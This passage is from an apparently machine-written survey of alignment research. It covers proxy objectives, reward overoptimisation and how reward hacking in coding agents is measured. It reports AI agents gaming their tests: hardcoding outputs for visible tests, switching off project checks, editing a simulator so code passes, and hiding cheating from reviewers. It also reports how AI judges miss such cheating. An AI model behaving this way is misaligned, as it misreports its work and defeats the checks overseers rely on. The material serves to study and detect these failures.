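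The bigger objection is that the calculation leaves out everyone who hasn't been born. Future people would lose little from a delay, but they would never live if humanity went extinct. Suppose their lives together matter 99 times as much as the lives of everyone now alive. Reducing the risk is then worth 100 times as much, the acceptable risk at launch in the 10% row drops from 20% to 0.25%, and the best wait becomes 53 years. Most people alive today would be dead by then. The 53-year figure doesn't account for other threats to humanity during the wait, which would be a reason to hurry, and in some growth models faster progress improves long-run survival by shortening a dangerous period.

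Bostrom's paper cites his 2003 finding that very long delays can be best when future generations count, but leaves that analysis for later. When he posted the paper online, he warned that choosing the best timeline overall would require considering other important factors. One defence of the narrower model is that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, or even to living people in other countries. The paper counts everyone alive equally, which is already more generous than most policy.

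People alive today may also care about more than their own lifespan. Many would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Bostrom includes this caution and finds that it lengthens the waits somewhat, but he doesn't include how much people care about their grandchildren. He expects older people to want an earlier launch than younger ones, other things being equal. However, in *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, calls the position abhorrent under present circumstances. Häggström worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

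Better medicine would reduce the number of deaths during a delay. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to about as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years would now. Anyone who wants more time for alignment therefore has a reason to support medical research that uses existing AI.

### Whether preferences are the right target

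In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept that AI needs alignment but think the field is trying to align it with the wrong thing. They criticise four common assumptions: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that aligning AI with one person means satisfying their preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their combined preferences.

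Researchers usually write the first assumption as a formula in which a person picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right).$$

Here $U$ is how much the person values the outcome, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose what they value. With two answers and $\beta = 1$, this becomes the formula that reward models use in RLHF. It treats mistakes as random, so they would average out if developers collected enough comparisons, but real mistakes are often systematic. If raters regularly mistake fluency for accuracy, more comparisons will only make the reward model's estimate of their preference for fluency more precise.

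The formula also assumes that people can rank any two options. A programmer who can't say whether a faster export justifies harder-to-read code may choose each version about half the time, and the reward model then gives the two versions about the same score. If they were equally good, making the fast version slightly faster would lead the programmer to prefer it, but often the programmer still can't decide.

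Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. A coding assistant might follow the norms of a good engineer. It would then tell the programmer that a test checks only a file name, even if the programmer just wanted the test to pass.

In the workshop paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) also distrust negotiation. They argue that even clear, consistent and locally accepted preferences can damage a society, and that people who tolerate bribery could negotiate a standard that tolerates it too. They propose a minimum standard that no preference can override, under which AI should aim at competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. For example, an assistant could write a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer testimonial.

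Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit because, if developers graded AI only on results, it would learn that exaggerating how well a treatment works makes patients more likely to keep taking it. They would rule out both the well-meant lies that training for outcomes can produce and the flattery that training for approval produces.

The proposal still depends partly on preferences, because the user's goal determines which outcome counts as success. It also still relies on proxies, since it would judge a business plan by whether the business survives, and factual accuracy by forecasting scores. Those are better measures than a rater's approval, but a capable system could still learn to exploit them.

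The strongest reply to both papers is that developers need alignment work to make AI systems meet any target. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to hack another company, so they weren't carrying out some group's misguided preferences. A developer who can't prevent that can't make an agent reliably lawful or honest either. The papers' criticism does count against collecting ever more preference data, particularly since models tend to do better on preference benchmarks as they become more capable anyway.

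### People whom AI harms today

Some critics think the research agenda also overlooks the people AI is already hurting. They argue that work on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from present harm, much of it to marginalised groups, who must wait for justice until others have dealt with speculative dangers. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument.

In Silva's count, 78% of ethics papers mention direct harm to society, but only 11% of safety papers do. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, none as its main topic. These figures come from titles and abstracts, and an abstract about the inner workings of a model may leave out any harm the work is meant to prevent. But the policies of frontier labs show a similar gap. They usually require action when a model becomes dangerous in areas such as biological weapons, hacking or loss of control, but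 most, unlike Nvidia's and Cohere's, have no trigger for discrimination.

Geoffrey Hinton says the threat of digital intelligence replacing humans is more serious than bias. Max Tegmark has said that once we are all extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". These arguments may justify putting more effort into extinction risk than into bias, but they don't show that the effort should come from people who work on bias. It could come from capability research, which is much larger.

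It isn't clear that safety research has taken much from ethics research so far. In Silva's count, ethics kept a 5% to 7% share of papers while the conferences nearly tripled in size, so the number of ethics papers must have at least doubled. Papers are only one measure, though, and Silva argues that safety has displaced ethics in politics, which a count of conference papers doesn't measure.

The two fields also study some of the same failures. One of the harms Silva cites is a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues explained in 2019 that the algorithm used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the algorithm rated them as healthier. It was optimising the wrong objective, a failure that doesn't require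 superintelligence.

Roytburg and Miller want the fields to work together. In their network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the links between the two. But 51% of those authors had used keywords from both fields, so the divide may be more about who works with whom than about what they study. Engineers also complain that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes in how they train a model. With the health algorithm that was easy enough, because developers could give it a better measure of illness.

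### Which objections would move effort

LeCun's objection implies that most extra alignment research would be premature, so it would leave the present division of effort unchanged. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 position would also have changed little inside the labs. Their current recommendations would move effort to control. Because control is part of safety research, a lab could follow their advice and double its safety budget without spending more on alignment.

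Bostrom's argument doesn't support cutting alignment research. In the table above, raising the yearly reduction in risk from 10% to 25% shortens the best wait by two years and more than halves the risk at launch, so under his model, existing people have a strong reason to fund better safety work. His argument is against slowing capability for decades to get that work. It also suggests that labs should keep researchers and chips in reserve for the months after AGI arrives, when he expects them to achieve the most.

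The critics of preferences would mostly change what alignment researchers do. Labs would collect fewer comparisons and spend more on measuring real outcomes, and they would need lawyers, professional bodies and ordinary users to help write the standards. Critics who focus on present harms would move effort further, to auditing the systems that hospitals, employers and landlords already use. That work needs access to records more than frontier chips, so it competes with alignment for grants and political attention but hardly for compute.

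## Do proxy objectives become too crude as capability grows?

A proxy objective that works for a weak AI system may be too crude for a strong one. If this is usually true, labs will need more alignment work with each generation of models just to keep models behaving as well as they do now.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI argued that as language models became more powerful, the data and metrics for each task were increasingly the bottleneck, and that this was already true of writing summaries. Researchers at the time usually trained a summariser to imitate human-written summaries and scored it with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. Both are poor proxies for quality. Imitation doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, and it teaches the model to copy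 poor summaries along with good ones. ROUGE can give a high score to a summary that has the right words but mixes up who did what.

### The summarisation experiment

The team used Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. Paid labellers made about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The team then used RLHF to train a summariser on these comparisons, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they had started with.

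Labellers preferred the output of a summariser trained on human feedback, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate won 43% of its comparisons. Part of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered their win rate by about five percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter version still won about 65% of the time.

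ROUGE became less useful as the summaries improved. It agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation-trained models, but only about 50% of the time on summaries from feedback-trained models, which is no better than chance. The learned reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time on those better summaries.

The team trained several summarisers with progressively weaker penalties, so that each was optimised more strongly for the reward model's score. Labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, although the reward model predicted further improvement. Under the strongest optimisation, higher scores went with worse summaries. Researchers call this overoptimisation, which means optimising a proxy past the point where further gains on it lower the true objective.

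### Wasted ability and active harm

People often conflate two claims about crude proxies. The first is that a crude proxy wastes a capable system, which could do better work than the proxy brings out. The second is that it makes a capable system harmful, because the system finds ways to raise its score that leave people worse off than a weaker system would have.

A coding assistant that could write a clear export function wastes its ability if it writes a clumsy one because the tests don't reward clarity. It does harm if it switches off the project's other checks so that its code passes, a trick that a weaker assistant might never have found.

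A lab loses money on waste, so it has a commercial reason to improve the proxy, whatever it thinks about risk. It has less commercial reason to prevent harm that falls on outsiders or stays hidden. So only the claim about harm gives much support to putting more effort into alignment than companies would choose to.

The 61% and 43% figures are good evidence of waste. The decline under heavy optimisation shows that a learned proxy can fail too. It doesn't show that the failure gets worse with more capable systems, because the team varied how hard it optimised while keeping the summariser's capability fixed.

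### How hard developers can push a proxy

The decline is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked out how the decline depends on the amount of optimisation. Asking people to judge enough outputs would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict its labels. Because the large model could score any answer cheaply, they could track the "true" reward throughout the optimisation.

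The simplest way to optimise against a proxy is best-of-$n$ sampling. The model writes $n$ answers to a question, and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. To measure how far this moves the output from what the starting model would have written, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the starting model gives an answer $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the optimised model gives it $\pi(y)$, then

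$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right],$$

where the average runs over answers from the optimised model. For best-of-$n$ sampling it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true reward follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $R$ is the average true reward, set to zero for the starting model. The coefficient $\alpha$ is how fast $R$ rises at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it as $d$ grows. The slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so $R$ peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ when $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$.

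With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, true reward peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$. At $d = 10$ the model is no better than when it started, and at $d = 12$ it is worse, with a reward of $-2.4$. These numbers are only an illustration, since reaching $d = 5$ by best-of-$n$ sampling would take about 200 billion answers per question. The largest test by Gao and colleagues used 60,000 answers, or a $d$ of about 3.2. But with a cruder proxy, best-of-$n$ sampling can reach the peak. If $\beta$ is 0.2, true reward peaks at $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 answers, and the peak is only half as high.

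The researchers chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results well at $n = 60{,}000$. For reinforcement learning, they found $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, which also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that this second formula also fits newer methods that train a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

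Larger reward models were harder to overoptimise. As the proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $\beta$ fell smoothly, so true reward peaked later and higher. The size of the policy, the model being trained, mattered much less. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started from a better position and gained less, but true reward peaked at almost the same $d$ for both, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly identical. The researchers had expected larger policies to overoptimise more, but they did not. This is direct evidence against the claim that capability makes a crude proxy harmful, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

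Random error in the proxy can't explain why true reward eventually falls. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and the noise varies as much as the quality does. Picking high-scoring answers then selects equally for quality and luck, so the real gain is half the apparent gain, but it never turns negative. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

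A capable policy might also manipulate the proxy deliberately. The researchers thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might stop working once models were strong enough. By 2026 some agents were altering their answers to hide cheating, so formulas from GPT-3-era models are a weak guide to current models.

### Newer tests of policy size and preference data

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) revisited the question of policy size by training four policies, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, to write stories. During training, AI judges compared pairs of stories, some naming the better one immediately and others reasoning in writing first. A larger model trained on Reddit votes stood in for human readers.

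With judges that answered immediately, larger policies did better throughout. With judges that reasoned first, the largest policy reached the highest peak but began to decline soonest. It peaked after about 130 of the 460 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy after about 320, and the two smallest near the end. This looks like the effect that Gao and colleagues expected and didn't find. But they measured distance from the starting model, while Raychev and colleagues counted training steps, and a larger policy may cover the same distance in fewer steps.

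Better judges helped. When Raychev and colleagues kept the policy at 4 billion parameters and enlarged the judge, story quality generally rose, even after the judge had become larger than the policy. So a growing policy doesn't have to outrun its proxy if the developer improves the proxy as well. Choosing a better judge is harder than it looks, however. The judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, yet they trained worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. (The two kinds of judge also differed in how the researchers had trained them, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.)

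The stand-in for human readers was also a crude proxy. In one setting, when a policy was at its highest-rated point, 94% of its stories began with the same line.

Collecting more human comparisons is the obvious way to improve a reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate what this buys. If $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow and $M$ is the number of comparisons, the best achievable gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

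$$\sqrt{\min(K, \ln M)}.$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, optimising harder brings no further benefit and risks a decline. For each extra unit of $K$ to be useful, a developer needs about 2.7 times as many comparisons. To double the gain, the developer has to raise $M$ to the fourth power, so a lab with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

The mathematical model behind the formula assumes that the quality of each possible answer is independent of the others, so learning that one answer is good gives no information about similar answers. Real reward models do generalise between similar answers, but the formula still explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. If Aouad and colleagues are right, collecting more of the same feedback is a poor way to keep a proxy reliable as optimisation gets stronger. Labs would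 need research to find better kinds of feedback.

### Sudden failures in more capable agents

The best-known evidence that greater capability can itself make a crude proxy harmful comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in simulations of road traffic, COVID policy and blood-glucose control, and in an Atari game. They made the agents more capable mainly by making their neural networks a hundred to ten thousand times larger.

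In one traffic simulation, the true objective was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Agents with small networks let their cars merge from a slip road onto the motorway, but agents with larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road so that the many drivers already on the motorway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because the stopped cars stayed stuck.

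For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as agents became more capable. In four of those cases the fall was sudden, because the agent switched to a different strategy once its network was large enough. Extending the trend from smaller agents would have given a developer little warning. Checking in advance whether the proxy tracked the true objective wouldn't have helped much either, since the two were strongly correlated in most cases.

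The kind of flaw seems to matter:

| Flaw in the proxy | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Measured the right things but gave them the wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
| Measured something different from the true objective | 4 | 3 |
| Measured the right thing over too small an area | 1 | 1 |

Nine cases can't establish a rule, and some depend on which objective the researchers chose to call the true one. In the glucose simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true objective was the cost of treatment. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and many patients would be happy with that trade-off. In the Atari game, the proxy rewarded a pilot for surviving without shooting. More capable agents survived longer and also scored more points, so greater capability helped.

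Pan and colleagues trained small networks from scratch, so the networks had no prior information about what people want from a road. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want, which might protect them from reward hacking, but *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It tests language models for unsafe behaviour in small grid-based games, where the agent can see its reward but not a separate safety score. Training on the visible reward reliably raised that reward, but the safety score did not improve and sometimes fell.

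Greater capability can also make a model less likely to cheat. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models that had begun solving problems honestly went back to cheating when honest solutions earned too little reward. Given easier problems, the model that solved more of them stayed honest, while the weaker one started cheating again. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions counted towards training, both models went back to cheating sooner.

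A better model solves more problems honestly, so it has less reason to cheat on the same tasks. But developers tend to give better models harder tasks. These opposing effects would fit the mixed results for current coding agents. *SpecBench* (2026) and *EvilGenie* (2025) found less reward hacking in some stronger models but couldn't show that the problem was disappearing.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reviewed the published evidence on reward hacking and found mixed results on whether it worsens as models become more capable. He suggests that anyone dividing a budget would do better to ask how fast the effort needed to keep a risk at a fixed level grows with model size. If a model of size $N$ needs alignment effort $aN^{b}$, and the lab's budget grows in proportion to $N$, then alignment needs a shrinking share of the budget when $b$ is below 1 and a growing share when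 it is above 1.

For risky attitudes that models express when asked, Canale measured $b$ at about 0.48. At that rate, a model ten times larger would need three times the effort, or less than a third of the earlier share. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users, the estimate was 0.89, but it was too uncertain to show whether $b$ is above or below 1. He didn't measure $b$ for reward hacking, and he found no earlier study that had measured such a rate directly for any risk. Without an estimate for reward hacking, the experiments can show that crude proxies sometimes cause harm, but not how much of a lab's budget should go to preventing it.

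### Objectives that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) explain mathematically why a proxy can help at first and do harm later. In their model, people care about several features of the world, but the objective they give an AI system includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so getting more of one feature eventually means having less of another.

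Their example is a system that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's well-being, and true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, which stands for users' limited attention. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because variety and well-being are harder to measure. Suppose the system starts with plenty of variety and well-being, and none of the four can fall below zero:

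| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Variety and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Full optimisation | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy raises true value at first, because the system is trading away things users have plenty of. With further optimisation, true value falls below where it started. The proxy rises throughout, so anyone watching only the proxy would see steady progress.

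The loss in this example is small because variety and well-being can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be as large as you like under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must end in a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, at least one of the things the objective omits must be able to fall far enough. When both hold, the result applies to any incomplete objective and any method of optimising it. Many things people value probably meet the second condition. For example, a system that runs a power grid can do far more damage than one day of poor service.

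The same model suggests that people can remedy this by stopping the system or changing its objective partway, each time choosing the things that matter most to them at that moment. Each step then improves true value, as long as the system doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. In the example, they would step in when all four features reached 5.

Under this condition, if a more capable system changes things ten times as fast, people have to revise its objective about ten times as often to get the same guarantee.

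### How much an AI system would need to know to be safe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that understands its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy. They ask how much information about people's real wishes the proxy must contain to prevent a catastrophe.

They define catastrophe relative to two baselines. The first is the best result from an agent that acts without knowing anything about its environment or what people want. For example, a robot with an untrained network will probably fall over, which is useless but harmless. The second is the result of expertly pursuing an objective that has nothing to do with what people want. This is much worse, because a very capable agent would reshape the world for no good reason. An outcome is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a safety threshold somewhere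 between the two. By this definition, a catastrophe need not kill anyone, but it leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing useful.

Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information a safe proxy must carry:

$$I \ge \frac{1}{p}\left[v \log_2\frac{v}{u} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-u}\right].$$

Here $I$ is the number of bits the proxy contains about the true objective, and $v$ is the safety threshold. $u$ is the average value of expertly pursuing an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. $p$ is the chance that a capable agent, if it tried, could bring about the specific outcome it is most able to achieve. This chance is usually tiny, because nobody can dictate exactly how the future will go. The designer therefore has to describe a great many acceptable outcomes, so that at least one turns out to be possible.

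If $v = 0.5$, $u = 0.01$ and $p$ is one in a billion, the expression in brackets comes to 2.33 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.33 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A human comparison supplies at most one bit, so the roughly 65,000 comparisons in the summarisation experiment supply at most 8 kilobytes in total. But labs pretrain their models on far more than 290 megabytes of text, and that text contains a lot about what people value.

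Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure for a coding agent that runs a company's software. They suggest that describing even one safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of them. The difference comes mostly from how rare they think safe outcomes are, and that rarity is very hard to estimate.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. This is its least realistic assumption, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most blackouts. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They argue that the required information stays enormous if the outcomes in each group are either all possible or all impossible. But a capable agent could almost always bring about some outcome in a broad group such as "the grid keeps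 running". If a few such groups covered most of what people care about, $p$ would be close to 1 and the minimum information required would fall to a few bits.

The best reply is that broad groups hide important differences. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent rewarded for reducing power cuts and passing safety simulations. Most power cuts happen when sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the sensors' limits and then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid keeps running, but with a much higher risk of a massive blackout.

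They also prove that limiting capability can help, a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". If the agent has to stay close to the harmless starting behaviours, and some of those behaviours are better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, some proxy and level of optimisation together do better than the harmless baseline. Too little optimisation achieves almost nothing, and too much can be catastrophic. This supports pacing in principle, since developers can get value from an imperfect objective if they limit how hard a system pursues it. But the theorem only proves that a good level exists, so a lab can't use it to find that level or to determine whether today's models are above or below it.

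### Whether real training meets these conditions

Labs revise the objectives they give a system. In RLHF, they can collect fresh comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated what this would achieve if every round worked equally well. Splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the true reward. With $d = 10$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ in their formula for reinforcement learning, one round gives a true reward of 0.8, two rounds give 3.6 and ten give 10. An eleventh adds less than 0.4. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that in practice, too, retraining slows overoptimisation but each round helps less than the last.

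Developers can also revise the objective continuously. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A policy can exploit a fixed bias like that throughout training. The paper's method feeds information about the policy's changing internal state into the reward model, so the scoring changes as the policy does.

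These methods weaken the case that catastrophe is inevitable, because Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for an objective that stays fixed. They acknowledge this limit and name continual learning of people's preferences as one of the most promising remedies. But revising the objective, like learning from deployment, works only if somebody notices what has gone wrong. If an agent hides its cheating, reviewers get false information and may revise the objective in the wrong direction.

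The theorem also applies only to objectives based on outcomes. Developers can reward or forbid actions directly, for instance by barring the grid agent from editing the simulator even if doing so would raise its score. Such rules can have gaps, since the agent could still change the data that goes into the simulator. Training a model to imitate people also targets actions, but it won't take a system far beyond what people already know how to do. A lab that wants AI to cure a cancer can't write down the steps, though it can reward the cure. The more labs use AI for such problems, the more they will rely on objectives based on outcomes.

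Finally, the agent in the theorem achieves the highest possible score. Real training usually stops much earlier or penalises a model for moving too far from where it started, roughly in line with Goldilocks' Law. Labs usually freeze the model's parameters before releasing it. A frozen model isn't searching for a higher reward, although training may have left it with habits that make it look as if it is. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such models are safe. An agent that kept learning from the number of power cuts while it ran the grid would fit their assumptions much better, especially if its operators rarely changed the objective.

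## How is the mismatch measured, and is it growing?

Nobody can directly measure the distance between a proxy and the true objective, because developers usually can't write down the true objective. Researchers instead choose a second proxy that the system hasn't been optimised for and look for cases where the two proxies disagree. How much mismatch they find depends heavily on how good the second proxy is.

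### Ways to catch a model gaming its tests

Suppose again that the project's test for the export button checks only for a file with the right name. A researcher could write a second test that compares the file's contents with the data, and keep it hidden until the coding assistant has finished. An assistant that wrote an empty file would pass the visible test but fail the hidden one, which researchers call a held-out test.

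Held-out tests are easy to run, but they flag honest mistakes as well as reward hacks. *EvilGenie* gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests, and 14 of their solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. On inspection, seven were reward hacks, three were rules of thumb that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests also missed three bad solutions, which used rules of thumb that happened to work on every test.

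Researchers can also plant a loophole, such as a file of expected answers where the assistant might look, and log whether the assistant opens it. Nobody has to judge the finished code, so the method works at any scale. But it detects only the use of loopholes that researchers thought of, and an assistant may open the file without using its contents. The assistant might also recognise that the file was planted.

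People or other models can also read the transcript, the record of an agent's commands and written reasoning. This can reveal tricks that nobody anticipated, and sometimes the reason for them. On the contest problems with sound tests, GPT-5 acting as a judge raised one false alarm and missed no known case of reward hacking. Contest programs are short, though, and *EvilGenie* compares this result with METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 on longer tasks, where the model cheated in 18 of 789 runs. There the AI judge missed 16.7% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the honest runs. At those rates, a judge reading 1,000 transcripts would catch 19 of 23 cheats but also flag 45 honest runs. About seven in ten flags would be false, so people would still have to check them.

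An audit before release combines several of these methods and adds information that only the developer has. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the auditors of GPT-5 had an AI system review the model's reasoning, which turned up many cases of cheating. They also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions to find out whether anything about the model made the results misleading. These audits cover models that a company is about to release, so they can miss what happens earlier, when the company's staff are already using or testing a model.

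### Large programs and hidden tests

*SpecBench*, published in May 2026 by researchers at Weco AI, applies held-out tests to much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a 1,500-line program that reads a common data format to a 110,000-line operating system kernel. The agent gets a full written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. The hidden tests combine features, as a real user would. They add no requirements beyond the specification, so a program that meets it should pass both sets.

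The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

If an assistant writes a database program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the hidden ones, the gap is 38 percentage points. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a small gap isn't always a good sign.

The researchers tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Nearly all came close to full marks on the visible tests, so those tests alone would have made the models look equally good. The stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their visible and hidden scores was smaller. The researchers measured strength by MMLU, an old multiple-choice test of general knowledge that is a crude guide to programming skill.

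Longer programs had larger gaps. The team found that the 90th percentile, the gap that nine runs in ten stay below, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. If it were 20 points for a 5,000-line program, we would expect about 47 for a 50,000-line program. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so the trend is a poor predictor of the gap in any single project.

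These two results imply opposite changes in the gap as models improve, because people give better models longer tasks. If a new model cut the gap by 15 points at every program length, but its users asked for programs ten times as long, the gap would end up 12 points larger than before.

### Gaming or mere inability

*SpecBench* calls the whole difference between visible and hidden test scores a "reward hacking gap", but much of it is probably due to inability. The clearest case of gaming came when OpenAI's Codex agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The agent produced a 2,900-line table of ready-made outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure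 around the agent kept the version that scored highest on the visible tests, which was the table.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent had written features separately and they didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows couldn't find columns that came from another table.

A customer can get a broken database and a perfect test report either because the model couldn't do the job or because it could but gamed the test instead. The difference matters for deciding how much alignment work to do. Inability should become less common as models get better at programming, so capability work will fix much of it. A model that could do the job but games the test needs better objectives or better training.

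Showing the agent some of the harder tests is one way to tell whether it couldn't do the work or had no reason to. If it only lacked a reason, the gap should close. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several others it hardly moved, probably because the work was too hard for the agents.

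Scores on visible and hidden tests can also differ without any gaming. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote another C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler's developers had checked it against a standard suite of more than 900 programs. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from faulty programs that a compiler should reject. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so nobody had checked how the compiler handled faulty ones.

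Researchers can also study the mismatch by questioning the model. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained open-weight models on programming problems with deliberately flawed tests. In their main run, the pass rate on the flawed tests reached 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% and then fell to 12%. During training, they asked the model whether a given solution was correct, whether the flawed tests would accept it, and how a wrong solution might pass them.

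In one example, the model seemed to treat its trick as a real solution at training step 40. Later it expressed doubt, and by step 140 it wrote that the trick was "not solving the problem" but would pass the tests, so the same code had arguably gone from a mistake to gaming. The answers also predicted how much a model would hack later, even while the visible rate of hacking was still low. However, the method relies on the model answering truthfully, and these models were far smaller than frontier models.

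### Cheating rates on three other benchmarks

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models office-like tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up code, with shortcuts available. The share of attempts in which a model took at least one shortcut ranged from 0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to 13.9%. Each model made about 275 attempts, so a result of 0% is still compatible with a true rate of up to 1.3%.

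General ability doesn't explain the differences. Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9%, yet o3's exploit rate was 11.8%. Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and pretraining, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mostly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of attempts (about two) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (about 38). That difference is too large to be due to chance, but the two training procedures also differed in other ways, so Thaman doesn't attribute all of it to reinforcement learning.

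The exploit rate also depends on the test environment. When Thaman restricted which files the agents could reach and checked their work more strictly, the average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed almost as many tasks as before. A developer can therefore lower the rate substantially without changing the model, but the model might still cheat in a less careful environment. In experiments by Beigi and colleagues, rewarding only correct solutions suppressed visible hacking, but the model could still describe the exploits and quickly went back to them when the flawed tests returned.

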